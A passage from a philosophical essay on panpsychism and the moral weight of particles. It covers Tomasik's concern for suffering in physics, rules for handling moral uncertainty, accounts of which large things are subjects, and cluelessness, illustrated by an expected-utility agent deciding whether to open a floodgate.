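years before a random fluctuation starts a new big bang. If those fluctuations have any moral weight, life is a negligible part of the total. He acknowledges that the cosmology is uncertain. The physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2014 that space which has settled down completely does not fluctuate in this way. Even then, Tomasik points out, ordinary matter still greatly outnumbers minds.

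All these figures compare totals, not how far an agent's acts would change them.

Tomasik raises a further difficulty, which is that weighing moral outlooks against each other can give different results depending on the choice of unit. Suppose the agent thinks that two outlooks are equally likely to be right. On one, an atom counts for 10⁻⁶⁰ as much as a person, and on the other for 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as much. If the agent gives a person a weight of 1 on both outlooks, an atom's average weight is about 5 × 10⁻⁶¹, and the atoms' total of 5 × 10¹⁹ far exceeds humanity's 10¹⁰. But the agent could equally well give an atom a weight of 1 on both. With the same probabilities, a person's average weight is then about 5 × 10⁹⁹, and humanity's total of 5 × 10¹⁰⁹ far exceeds the atoms' 10⁸⁰.

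Russellian panpsychists can avoid this problem. They think that whether an electron feels anything is a matter of fact, and that a person's pain is equally bad either way. They can therefore hold the person's moral weight fixed and treat their doubts about electrons like any other uncertainty. Tomasik can't, because he thinks the disagreement is about attitudes. So the argument from small credences is a bigger threat to Russellians than to Tomasik.

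### Tomasik's split, and whether a maximiser could adopt it

Tomasik does not let the largest number decide everything. He suggests dividing his effort and donations among several levels of concern:

- 10 percent for animals that clearly suffer, especially in the wild
- 25 percent for insects and other creatures whose capacity to suffer is less certain
- 40 percent for digital minds that may exist in the far future
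- 25 percent for the most speculative possibilities, including suffering in fundamental physics

He compares this to a parliament in which different moral outlooks have seats. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the agent thinks it is to be true, and the agent does what the parliament would decide.

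An agent that strictly maximises expected value would rarely divide its effort like this. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of a donor who is torn between treating children for worms and funding soup kitchens. She has 60 percent credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good if it goes to deworming, and 40 percent in a theory on which soup kitchens do five times as much good. If she gives *d* percent of her money to deworming, the expected value is

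$$0.6(100+4d)+0.4(500-4d)=260+0.8d$$

This is highest when *d* is 100, so she should give everything to deworming. A 60–40 split would be worse by her own calculation.

The donor has a reason to split her money if each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Suppose that every doubling of the effort spent on a cause adds the same amount of good, and that *aᵢ* measures how much is at stake in cause *i*. A maximiser with a share *xᵢ* for each cause would then choose the shares to make

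$$\sum_i a_i \ln x_i$$

as large as possible, which means making each share proportional to *aᵢ*. It would adopt Tomasik's split only if the stakes happened to be in the ratio 10:25:40:25. If physics had ten billion times as much at stake as the other causes combined, they would get about a ten-billionth of the effort between them. The split could be right if effort spent on physics achieved very little, but that would be a coincidence.

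The maximiser could instead rescale the outlooks so that none has larger stakes than the others. If Tomasik's percentages are his credences and returns don't diminish, it would then spend everything on digital minds. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that rescaling also removes differences in stakes that ought to count. He imagines someone who finds Singer's view that the well-off must give up a great deal to save lives as plausible as Dudeism, a religion modelled on a film character, which teaches people to take it easy. Rescaling would give the two outlooks equal weight in that person's decisions.

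Tomasik's split does follow from a rule that treats moral outlooks as parties striking a bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine such a rule, based on the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose that outlook *i* has credence *pᵢ* and gains *kᵢ* units of value for each unit of effort spent on its cause. If bargaining starts from the point where every outlook gets nothing, the rule chooses the shares that maximise

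$$\prod_i (k_i x_i)^{p_i} = \left(\prod_i k_i^{p_i}\right)\left(\prod_i x_i^{p_i}\right)$$

The agent's choice does not change the first bracket on the right, so the size of the stakes does not affect that choice. The second bracket is largest when each share equals the corresponding credence, *xᵢ* = *pᵢ*. The delegates for physics therefore get 25 percent, however many atoms there are.

This rule conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of independence. Suppose there are only two outlooks, each with 50 percent credence. Giving everything to one outlook's cause leaves the other's with nothing, so both options score zero and the agent is indifferent between them. But if the agent tosses a coin to decide which cause gets everything, each cause has an expected share of half, so the coin toss scores above zero. By the independence axiom, a gamble between two equally good options cannot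 be better than either.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that the bargaining rule ranks splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it equally, though people who want to split would probably be unhappy with the coin. They tentatively prefer a version of maximising. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a different version of bargaining, which allots each outlook a share of the money and trades that share only for a deal that is better by that outlook's standards. Tomasik could use either rule to justify his percentages, but an agent that maximises a single utility function could not. Its designers would have to choose a weight for the experience of atoms and accept whatever the agent did after multiplying that weight by 10⁸⁰.

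## The view that panpsychism leaves moral standing roughly where it was

A panpsychist who designs an agent could avoid this multiplication by giving an atom's experience no weight at all. That would be consistent, because panpsychism alone does not show which things matter. Roelofs and Kuske separate three questions:

- Which things are conscious?
- What kind of consciousness gives a thing moral standing?
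- Which things have that kind?

Someone can believe that every particle has experience and still hold that a rock as a whole has none, that only beings that can feel good or bad have moral standing, and that feeling good or bad requires a nervous system. Only animals, and any machines that resemble them closely enough, would then have moral standing, as many people who reject panpsychism already think.

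### Which large things are subjects

Everyone in a crowd can have a headache without the crowd having one. Panpsychists disagree about which large things are subjects in their own right and which, like the crowd, are only made up of subjects.

Universalists count everything as a subject, mainly because there seems to be no sharp, non-arbitrary line between things unified enough to be one subject and things that aren't. Roelofs, who defends the view, allows a possible exception for collections whose parts do not physically interact, but this excludes almost nothing because gravity is so pervasive. On this view, a rock, a plant, a star and a computer are all subjects, and so is the rock taken together with the star.

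On biological accounts, the only subjects besides the fundamental things are living organisms, which qualify because they maintain themselves. The philosopher Freya Mathews, who holds such a view, contrasts an organism with a heat-seeking missile. The missile has no ends of its own, so it doesn't matter to it whether it hits anything. Mathews also counts the whole universe as a subject.

Integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, measures how much information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. A system is conscious if it is more integrated than the smaller systems inside it and the larger ones it belongs to. The theory is not quite panpsychism, because a water molecule could be conscious in the air and lose its consciousness when a brain absorbs it. Panpsychists who borrow from the theory hold that the molecule keeps its experience,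 and use the measure only to decide when many experiences combine into one. Cermeño Aínsa (2025), in *Evaluating Panpsychism*, argues that panpsychist theories are more likely to succeed if they are compatible with integrated information theory. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch thinks a plant would be a society of cells and not an individual, because the cells are probably more integrated than the plant. Rocks and stars are probably not individuals either, for similar reasons.

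Followers of Whitehead distinguish compound individuals, Charles Hartshorne's term, from mere aggregates. In a compound individual, the experiences of many small parts feed into one dominant experience, which guides the whole. An animal with a brain is the standard example. A rock contains a vast number of tiny experiences but no dominant one, so it is an aggregate, and there is nothing it is like to be the rock. Whitehead compared plants to democracies because no part of a plant seems to be in charge.

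On all four accounts the particles have experience. The table shows whether the whole thing is a subject as well.

| Account | Rock | Plant | Star | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological | No | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated information | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Not if it is digital |
| Whiteheadian | No | Probably not | No | Not without a dominant experience |

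Panpsychists can also borrow stricter tests from other scientific theories. One test is whether an animal is capable of flexible, complex learning, as vertebrates, octopuses and insects apparently are and jellyfish apparently are not. A panpsychist who adopts this test would recognise roughly the same large subjects of experience as a biologist who thinks electrons feel nothing.

Panpsychism alone therefore does not show whether a computer is conscious. In *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?*, Robert Long uses GPT-4 as an example and concludes that panpsychism entails "surprisingly little" about AI. Physicalists have to work out which physical processes are conscious experiences, dualists which processes accompany them, and panpsychists which processes combine small experiences into a large one. Long infers that confidence in panpsychism doesn't commit a person to any minimum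 confidence that AI systems are conscious. He adds that the proponents of integrated information theory deny that digital computers can be conscious. A universalist has to call the computer a subject, but only in the sense that the desk under it is also one, and universalism doesn't link the computer's experience to the words on its screen.

### What an electron's movements show

A panpsychist who denies that a rock is a subject still holds that its electrons are, and so needs a reason to deny electrons moral standing. The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests that a property "so ubiquitous cannot in itself have any ethical significance". Roelofs and Kuske doubt that many panpsychists will accept this, because those who argue for panpsychism usually treat consciousness as something deep and important. They think it is better to hold that only some kinds of experience, such as pleasure and pain,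 matter morally, and that electrons lack them.

Tomasik has suggested that electrons crudely detect and avoid harm, since each moves away from the others. Roelofs and Kuske reply with an argument from symmetry. Two electrons that move apart could be escaping the pain of being close, but they could equally be seeking the pleasure of being far apart, or enjoying the push. When the forces on an electron balance, it may be content or in torment. Any account of an electron's pains predicts exactly the same movements if the pains are replaced with pleasures.

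If human pain must come from particles that already have some valence, as the derivation argument claims, then electrons feel good or bad, but nobody can tell which. Someone unconvinced by that argument may take the symmetry as evidence that electrons feel neither, since they behave neither like a creature in pain nor like one enjoying itself.

That last inference needs support. An electron would move as it does whether it felt pain, pleasure or nothing, so its movements alone shouldn't change anyone's confidence that it has valence. Roelofs and Kuske support the inference with a view many panpsychists hold, that the kinds of experience a thing has correspond to how it functions. If pleasure and pain each go with a distinctive pattern of functioning, and electrons are too simple for either pattern, then electrons probably feel neither. Without that premise, the symmetry argument defeats Tomasik's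 reason for thinking that electrons suffer but gives no reason to think that they don't.

The argument may also apply to more than electrons. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, who let bumblebees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated ones, but less so when these held sweeter sugar water. Roelofs and Kuske think there is more basis for telling pleasure from displeasure in a system that trades drives off against each other. The experiment certainly shows that the bees weigh heat against sugar. But an agent's choices reveal only the gaps between its utilities, not where zero is, so a bee that finds heat painful and one that finds coolness pleasant could make the same choices. Other evidence is needed to distinguish them. For example, snails and fly larvae that receive an electric shock become jumpy about unrelated things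 for some time afterwards, which resembles human anxiety more than a response to a missed pleasure.

### Where pleasure and pain might begin

If electrons lack valence, it has to come from somewhere else, and Roelofs and Kuske think a suitable arrangement of neutral experiences might be enough. They mention Freud's idea that the mind must first "bind" raw excitations before the drive towards pleasure can govern them. A simpler comparison is with music, where two notes can be dissonant together although neither is dissonant alone. This shows that a whole can have a striking quality that none of its parts has, though it doesn't show that pain arises in the same way.

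Some panpsychists think valence begins with life. Philip Goff sees a plant's growth towards the light as a conscious drive, and the biologist František Baluška and the psychologist Arthur Reber think even a single cell can evaluate what it meets as good or bad for itself. Organisms have interests in one sense, since they can be healthy or diseased.

Roelofs and Kuske set out a case for drawing the line at nervous systems instead. What is biologically good for an organism often differs from what feels good to it. An injury under anaesthetic damages tissue without hurting, and contraception blocks the body's reproductive function while often making a person's life much better. Plants may not even have a self that things can go well or badly for. If a gardener grafts a branch from one tree onto another, the branch's leaves carry on as before and show no sign of registering which tree they belong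 to. An animal's brain, by contrast, collects signals from the whole body and distinguishes the body from its surroundings.

Panpsychism may still shift moral standing a little. Someone who thinks that most matter is wholly unconscious needs strong evidence to conclude that an ant is conscious, while a panpsychist needs only enough evidence that the ant is one unified subject. Roelofs and Kuske expect the typical panpsychist to be confident about insects and unsure about plants, where other people tend to be confident about mammals and birds and unsure about insects. Zakeri reaches a similar practical result from macropsychism, which extends consciousness to all physical objects. On his reading, rocks have moral standing too, but people have duties only to animals and plants.

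### Subjects inside the brain

Restricting moral standing to nervous systems may not keep it where it was, because a nervous system could contain more than one subject. *Panpsychism's problem of evil?* (Coleman, 2025) presents a letter to Coleman from "Vincent", his visual cortex. Vincent processes whatever Coleman looks at, cannot stop or choose what to process, and considers himself a slave. He has billions of neurons, far more than an insect, but unlike the insect he has no body to run. Vincent is not in pain, but he suspects that the brain's pain circuits are much worse off.

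The letter is a joke, but its argument is serious. If a person's rich experience comes from the experiences of their brain areas, those areas probably have fairly rich experiences too. Unlike an electron, a pain circuit has the kind of structure that people associate with suffering, so even a sentientist who counts only pleasure and pain would have to include it.

Panpsychists who use integrated information to decide when experiences combine can deny that the visual cortex is a separate subject if the whole conscious system is more integrated than the cortex. The cortex's particles would still be subjects. Universalists cannot give this reply, since they think every part of the brain is a subject. They would have to argue that these inner subjects lack interests of their own, perhaps because a brain area that only reacts to incoming signals cannot direct its own thoughts.

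### Morozov's normative problem

Most people think it would be wrong to step on a squirrel but not on an acorn. Sentientists explain the difference by saying that the squirrel has experience and the acorn does not. In *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, Morozov (2025) argues that panpsychists cannot give this explanation, because in their view everything has experience, including acorns.

Morozov thinks sentientism is too well supported to abandon. He borrows the philosopher François Kammerer's case of a man who wakes every night, lies paralysed in agony for two hours, and forgets it by morning. The agony never shows in anything the man does or reports, but inflicting it on someone would plainly be wrong, and it seems to be wrong because of how the pain feels.

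Morozov examines four ways out and finds each of them wanting.

Panpsychists could say that only pleasant, unpleasant or motivating experiences matter morally. Morozov objects that nobody knows whether particles have these. He imagines a jelly-like creature, a "slime", that may or may not feel pain, and thinks it would be prudent to limit what people do to it. The same caution would apply to particles. If panpsychists reply that pain requires a complex nervous system, Morozov argues that either pain can be explained in terms of something simpler, in which case panpsychism has no advantage over physicalism, or it emerges inexplicably in brains, which is the kind of emergence panpsychists wanted to avoid.

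The objection from caution is weak when applied to electrons. A person who is unsure whether the slime feels pain can leave it alone, but the symmetry argument gives no reason to think that electrons prefer being left alone. The dilemma also omits Roelofs and Kuske's option of building pain from neutral experiences. Panpsychists who take this option still have an account of where experience comes from, which physicalists lack.

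Panpsychists could say that pain matters because the sufferer judges it to be bad, so only fairly sophisticated minds have moral standing. Morozov compares the slime, now assumed to feel pain, with a robot that functions exactly like a human being but has no experience. Only the robot can evaluate its own states. Even so, torturing the slime for fun seems wrong, while the robot seems to have no welfare to harm.

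Morozov names the strategy of accepting the result after the Manichaeans, members of an ancient religion who believed that walking on the ground or working in a field hurt the soul in nature. People have widened their moral concern many times before, and care for the environment is already popular. But most people want to protect rivers and forests for the sake of the people and animals that depend on them. A panpsychist would have to explain why a lifeless landscape matters for its own sake.

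Panpsychists could retreat to panprotopsychism, the view that matter has only the makings of experience. The best-developed version of this view, panqualityism, is the most promising of the four.

Morozov doesn't claim to have refuted panpsychism, and Frolov (2025), in *Is It Permissible to Make Moral Arguments Against Metaphysical Theories?*, thinks even his more modest conclusion needs care. If two views together imply something false, at least one is false, but this does not show which. Frolov himself rejects sentientism, partly because he thinks slandering the dead can be wrong even if nobody living is affected. He also questions whether moral intuitions are evidence about what matter is like. The length of a flagpole's shadow is evidence of the sun's height because the shadow would change if the sun were higher, but people would probably feel the same way about acorns whether or not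 panpsychism were true. Frolov accepts only a practical version of the argument, on which overhauling morality for panpsychism would be burdensome without stronger evidence.

Whether panpsychism extends moral standing to acorns such as Morozov's also depends on which version is true. On the integrated-information account, the acorn itself is probably not a subject, and stepping on it destroys none of its particles. On a biological account, it may well be a subject, because a healthy acorn is alive.

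### Qualities that nobody experiences

Panqualityists believe that the basic properties of matter are qualities such as the redness of a tomato as someone sees it, or the hurtfulness of a pain. People experience these qualities, but in an electron they occur without anyone experiencing them. On this view, the electron is not a subject, so sentientists have no reason to give it moral standing. Coleman endorses panqualityism in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* (2016) and argues that it also avoids panpsychists' notorious difficulty in explaining how many small subjects could combine into a large one.

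Morozov objects that the panqualityist must still explain how subjects arise from a world without any. *Panqualityism, Awareness and the Explanatory Gap* develops a similar worry about awareness. A panqualityist might say that a person is aware of a quality when their brain represents it in the right way. But it seems possible to imagine a Q-zombie, a being whose brain contains the same qualities and represents them in the same way, although nobody is there to experience them. If such a being is possible, qualities and brain organisation are not enough to produce a subject.

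The panqualityist can reply that a person just is a collection of qualities with the right access to one another, so there is no distinct self for the Q-zombie to lack. This reply has moral consequences. Many people think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five, because the patient who dies gains nothing from the others' survival. That thought relies on what philosophers call the separateness of persons. If there are no distinct selves, it is harder to say why a loss to one person that benefits others differs from a loss that someone accepts today for their own benefit next year.

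Panqualityists could accept consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results. They could instead keep the rule against killing but reformulate it so that it gives everyone the same aims, or deny that moral theories divide neatly into those that do this and those that don't. Panqualityism can therefore exclude electrons from moral consideration, but doing so may require changing what people owe each other.

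### Reasons to doubt that suffering is widespread

Some people are born unable to feel pain, and some apparently never suffer. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, treats them as counterexamples to the idea that suffering is a general feature of matter or life. Their brains are full of electrons, cells and electrical signals, so none of these seems to be enough for suffering. Anyone who is currently comfortable provides the same evidence. Parts of such a person's brain might suffer without their knowing, but Vinding points out that the processes they are conscious of also involve countless particles, and these produce no noticeable suffering.

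This is a reason to doubt that every particle suffers, but a weaker reason to doubt that some feel good and others feel bad. A mind made of tiny pleasures and pains might feel neutral, just as a photograph made of tiny black and white dots can look evenly grey.

Vinding's other main argument rests on how specific suffering is. Nobody thinks that an electron might want to go to a Taylor Swift concert and post about it on Instagram, because that desire requires elaborate brain structures and knowledge of the culture. Vinding acknowledges that suffering is less specific than this desire, but in animals it also depends on particular genes and neural structures. If simple systems generally could suffer, suffering should not depend on such a narrow set of structures.

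Tomasik would probably reply that there is no sharp cut-off. If someone simplified a suffering brain one neuron at a time, no single removal would seem to end its suffering, so perhaps a trace would remain at the end. But the same argument applies to the concert-goer's desire, and hardly anyone would conclude that an electron has a trace of that. The disagreement is over what suffering is. Electrons may suffer a little if suffering is any tendency to move away from something, but not if it is a particular way that brains integrate information that something is wrong with the body.

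Doubts of this kind lower the probability that atoms suffer without reducing it to zero, and with 10⁸⁰ atoms, even a very small probability can imply a large amount of expected suffering. Vinding replies that speculative risks exist on both sides. Campaigning for electrons might distract people from worse suffering, or convince them that everyone who worries about suffering is a crank. Vinding also mentions a lexical view, on which no amount of "micro-discomfort" could be worse than one case of extreme suffering.

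In its strictest form, a utility-maximising agent cannot adopt this view. It would accept any amount of micro-discomfort to avoid even the smallest chance of extreme suffering. There would then be no probability at which it was indifferent between certain micro-discomfort and a gamble between extreme suffering and nothing bad at all, so it would violate the continuity axiom. The agent could instead put a ceiling on how much micro-discomfort counts. Suppose one case of extreme suffering has a utility of −100, and *n* units of micro-discomfort have a utility of

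$$-99\left(1-e^{-n/k}\right)$$

where *k* is a large positive number. However large *n* becomes, the total never falls below −99. But an extra unit now matters less the more discomfort there already is. To decide how much the electrons in the reservoir matter, the agent would need to estimate the discomfort of electrons in galaxies it can never reach.

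## Whether anyone can make things better or worse for particles

An agent could work out how much an electron matters and still not know what to do about the floodgate. Gottlieb and Fischer find it plausible that electrons have moral standing but doubt that this gives anyone a reason to act differently.

They care about this partly because absurd practical consequences count against a theory. David Lewis held that every possible world is as real as this one. Many people found this incredible, but Lewis pointed out that an incredulous stare is not an argument. Mark Heller later gave a much better reason to reject the view when he objected that it would make it permissible to let a child drown. Panpsychism is easier to accept if it only adds a vast number of subjects whom nobody knows how to help.

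### Annihilation as the death of an electron

If moving an electron leaves its experience unchanged, an agent would have to do something more drastic to affect its welfare. Gottlieb and Fischer consider pair annihilation, in which an electron collides with a positron, its antimatter counterpart, and both disappear, producing two photons, or particles of light. Physicists do this in accelerators, and hospitals do it every day in PET scans. The patient receives a radioactive tracer that emits positrons, and a single dose destroys trillions of electrons.

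The collision may be too quick for the electron to feel anything. But a woman who dies instantly in her sleep feels nothing either, and most people think she has lost something. Deprivationists say that what she has lost is the future she would otherwise have had. Her death is bad for her if that future would have been good, and good for her if it would have been miserable. Suppose an electron would have lasted another *T* years, with an average welfare of *v* per year. Its loss is then

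$$v \times T$$

*T* could be many times the present age of the universe, so the loss could be large even if *v* is tiny. If *v* is negative, the electron is better off annihilated.

Gottlieb and Fischer see three problems with treating annihilation as a harm or a benefit. One is that Epicureans deny that death is good or bad for the one who dies. If they are right, the PET scan does not harm electrons by ending their lives.

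Electrons may also be the wrong things to worry about, since the fundamental things may be ones that nobody can hurt or destroy. Tomasik raises a related doubt in his essay on Reducing Suffering. On one reading of modern physics, an electron is a disturbance in a field that fills all of space, like a wave on the sea. The field remains when the electron is destroyed, as the sea does when a wave breaks, so it is unclear whether any subject has died. And if photons are fundamental too, they presumably have experiences, so annihilation would end two lives and start two more.

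The most serious problem is that nobody knows whether *v* is positive or negative. The scan may deprive trillions of electrons of long, pleasant lives or release them from long, horrible ones.

Gottlieb and Fischer accept Eden Lin's view that whatever is ultimately good for one welfare subject is good for all of them, so if pleasure is good for an eagle, it is good for an electron. The difficulty is finding out what an electron enjoys. Bats are alien to people too, but nobody doubts that a bat would suffer if someone cut off its wings without an anaesthetic. If an eel kept swimming away from other eels, its evolution and physiology would support the guess that it disliked their company. Nothing similar supports that guess about an electron, which would move in the same way whether it was escaping pain or seeking pleasure. Even plants are easier than electrons, because if plants are conscious,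 people already have some idea of what harms them.

### The comparison with distant aliens

Gottlieb and Fischer's comparison of electrons with sentient aliens outside our light cone is misleading in one respect. We can affect electrons, unlike the aliens, but we can't tell what electrons experience, if anything.

The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Let *D(s)* be the difference that opening the gate would make to a group's total welfare if the world were in state *s*. For the aliens,

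$$D(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s$$

For the electrons, all that Gottlieb and Fischer's argument could support is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,D(s) = 0$$

The agent's choice makes no difference to the aliens, even if the agent is completely wrong about what they are like. But its expected effect on the electrons may be zero only because a huge possible benefit and a huge possible harm cancel out, in which case it would no longer be zero if the agent's probabilities shifted towards either one.

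### When help and harm cancel

Suppose the reservoir holds a billion litres of water, and so about 3 × 10³⁵ electrons. Opening the gate will make either every electron better off by an amount *δ* or every electron worse off by the same amount. If the agent gives probability *p* to the first possibility, and *N* is the number of electrons, the expected change in their welfare is

$$pN\delta-(1-p)N\delta=(2p-1)N\delta$$

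When *p* is exactly 0.5, this is zero however many electrons there are, so the agent can go back to comparing the field with the village.

Now let *p* be 0.501, so that the odds are 50.1 to 49.9, and let *δ* be 10⁻³⁰ on the scale where losing the field costs 10 and losing the village costs 300. The expected benefit to the electrons is

$$0.002 \times 3\times10^{35} \times 10^{-30} = 600$$

This is twice the value of saving the village. If *p* were 0.499, the agent would have an equally strong reason to keep the gate shut, and would do so even if that were certain to flood the village. In the original example, opening the gate was better for the people by 5 units, but the effect on the electrons would outweigh this if *p* fell below about 0.499992.

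An act that affected all 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would be even more sensitive. At odds of 50.1 to 49.9, the expected effect would be 2 × 10⁷⁷ times *δ*, which would outweigh the village unless *δ* were below about 10⁻⁷⁵. No agent could affect all these atoms, since most are in galaxies beyond its reach, but affecting a tiny fraction of them would raise the same problem.

The effects on so many electrons need not actually cancel out, whatever the agent believes. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, uses the theory of random walks to reject the similar idea that the countless unforeseen effects of everyday acts cancel out. If a walker takes *n* steps, each equally likely to be forwards or backwards, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of *n*.

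If the effect on each of the reservoir's 3 × 10³⁵ electrons were a separate coin toss, the agent could ignore them, because the square root of that number is about 5 × 10¹⁷, which is negligible when multiplied by 10⁻³⁰. But electrons are all alike and obey the same laws, so whatever is good for one is probably good for others in similar conditions. The effects may well be all good or all bad, in which case the agent would make a difference of 300,000 units without knowing whether it was for better or worse.

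### Whether equal credence is justified

Greaves defends equal credence in some cases. Suppose a man stops to help an old lady across the road. He delays other pedestrians by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and which children they conceive, and may lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But walking past her could lead to the same dictator in exactly parallel ways. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The man should give the two possibilities equal credence, so the dictator makes no difference to his expected-value calculation.

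This reasoning relies on some form of the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from an unseen shelf. The chance that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten colours, including red. Greaves argues that a restricted version must still be right, and that it clearly applies when every story has an exact counterpart.

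The electrons seem to be such a case. For any theory on which opening the gate hurts them, there is another with pain and pleasure swapped, on which opening it helps them. Adding the possibility that they feel no difference doesn't affect this balance, as long as help and harm remain equally likely.

Tomasik thinks that people who say the electrons cancel out are moving "too fast", because a little more thought might turn up reasons to expect an imbalance. His essay mentions a few. Schopenhauer saw gravity and electricity as forms of a will whose endless striving causes suffering, and some Buddhists would count attraction as well as repulsion as striving. On the other hand, perhaps matter would on the whole prefer to spread out and cool down, which it will do anyway. These reasons are weak, but they aren't symmetrical. Tomasik thinks it about equally likely that happiness or suffering predominates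 in physics, because processes that resemble seeking should roughly balance those that resemble avoidance. But a rough balance isn't enough, because the agent multiplies any remaining imbalance by the number of particles.

The agent's values can also upset the balance. Suppose an electron's life is equally likely to be pleasant or unpleasant, to the same degree, but the agent thinks suffering counts twice as much as happiness. The expected value of the electron's continued existence is then

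$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$$

and annihilating it is an improvement. Gottlieb and Fischer wonder whether panpsychists would have to oppose antimatter engines because they destroy electrons. This agent would have a reason to build them, though it has no idea whether any particular electron is happy.

Greaves contrasts the case of the old lady with cases of complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable effects would be systematically better, some reasons to think the other's would be, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is giving away bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are inconclusive, but that doesn't mean they balance exactly.

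If Schopenhauer's view deserves any weight, the electron case begins to resemble the bed net case. It is still closer to the old lady case than most real decisions are, because there is so little evidence on either side. It may not be possible to draw a line between the two kinds of case. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

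### Having no definite credence

For complex cases, Greaves explores the idea that a rational agent should have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that a precise figure would radically understate how uncertain people are about the indirect effects of interventions such as bed nets. Precision looks even less reasonable for electrons, because any exact probability that they enjoy moving to lower potential energy, such as 50.03 percent, would be made up.

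Suppose the agent's probabilities that opening the gate helps the electrons range from 0.499 to 0.501. The expected effect on them then ranges from −600 to +600. Opening the gate is better for the people by 5, so its overall advantage ranges from −595 to +605. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, on which an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility on every one of the agent's probabilities. By this rule, the agent has no preference between opening the gate and keeping it shut, and may do either.

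This is worse than the result Gottlieb and Fischer wanted. They argued that people's reasons for acting would not change, but here the electrons remove the agent's reason to protect the village.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to recover the ordinary verdict. Under their "bottom-up" rule, the agent sets aside every beneficiary for whom it is clueless about which act is better, and decides based on the rest. It therefore sets aside the electrons, considers only the farmer and the villagers, and opens the gate. Most people would probably reason this way if they became convinced that electrons could suffer.

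However, the rule can go wrong. Suppose an act takes 1 unit from a person, gives 10 to one electron and takes 5 from another, but nobody can tell which electron will gain. The total gain is 4 either way. But if the agent's probabilities are vague enough, it is clueless about each electron separately, so it sets both aside and rejects the act to spare the person the loss of 1 unit. Kollin and colleagues prefer a "top-down" rule, which avoids this mistake by having the agent consider the largest groups of beneficiaries about whom it is not clueless. Both rules can rank options in a circle, like the novels in the money pump, but Kollin and colleagues argue that an agent could avoid losing money by applying bracketing to whole sequences of choices.

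An agent that maximises a single expected utility cannot use any of these rules. The maximality rule violates completeness, and circular rankings violate transitivity. The agent must use a precise *p*. If its designers choose 0.5, they get the convenient answer, but they need a reason for choosing exactly 0.5.

### Changing physics on a large scale

The agent at the dam can do little to electrons except move them. Tomasik imagines a far more advanced civilisation discovering that processes in the sun are more painful than those in asteroids, and speeding up the conversion of solar matter into heavy elements. Or it might find that dense stars contain less suffering than diffuse ones. It could not look after atoms one by one, though, because anything able to supervise an atom would itself consist of many atoms.

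It might also change how much experience there is, perhaps by altering temperatures. Landauer's principle in physics says that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy, where *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant. The same energy can therefore pay for a hundred times as many erasures at 3 degrees above absolute zero as at room temperature. If the simple physical operations that Tomasik regards as faintly mental follow a similar rule, cooling matter would change how many of them occur. These are guesses about what kind of thing might work, and he says that it seems almost absurd at present to ask which physical processes suffer more.

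Tomasik takes the possibility seriously because physics will outlast all intelligent life by an enormous margin. If a civilisation found a permanent way to make physical processes slightly less unpleasant, nearly all of the benefit would come after its own extinction. He argues that acting sooner would matter for an astronomical number of years, even if random fluctuations would eventually produce another superintelligence that made the same change. Besides, if several lasting changes were possible, a superintelligence descended from humanity would pick the one it preferred, whereas one that arose by chance would in effect pick at random.

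That might not be the one Tomasik would prefer. He wants to reduce suffering, but many people would gladly make the universe livelier, with more happiness and more suffering in it. He is unsure whether people with his priorities should even publicise the subject.

Tomasik also doubts whether the amount of experience can change at all. If it depends directly on energy, the law of conservation of energy may fix the total, and a civilisation could at most improve the quality of the experience. When an electron and a positron annihilate during a PET scan, the two photons carry away all their energy, so the amount of experience would stay the same.

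The far future may also be less eventful than Tomasik's argument requires. Carroll and colleagues argue that empty space eventually stops fluctuating, because once it has completely settled, nothing in it is far enough out of balance to turn quantum uncertainty into actual events. If they are right, there may then be no processes left to improve. Tomasik replies that space would take far longer to settle than intelligent life is likely to last, but he admits that their claim makes his argument less decisive.

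This world may also be a computer simulation. If so, its programmers would probably save effort by simulating most atoms only when someone looked closely, so there would be far fewer atoms to worry about. The atoms in the programmers' own world would be much harder to influence.

### Paying for research

Gottlieb and Fischer consider the objection that if only ignorance stops people from helping electrons, perhaps they should spend a great deal on finding out what electrons like. They reply that this objection needs "some kind of maximising decision theory", which is controversial. They also argue that there is no duty to try, because nobody knows how to begin and the chance of success is vanishingly small.

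Many people would accept this. A doctor who declines to give up her practice for a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of success has done nothing wrong, however much good the project might do. But an agent that maximises expected utility cannot dismiss the project so easily, because it multiplies the value of success by the probability, and a large enough value can make up for a small probability.

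Suppose some feasible act would change the total welfare of electrons by *S*, for better or worse, and research has a probability *q* of revealing which. If the agent gives probability *p* to the act being beneficial, the expected value of the research, before subtracting its cost, is

$$q \times S \times \min(p,\,1-p)$$

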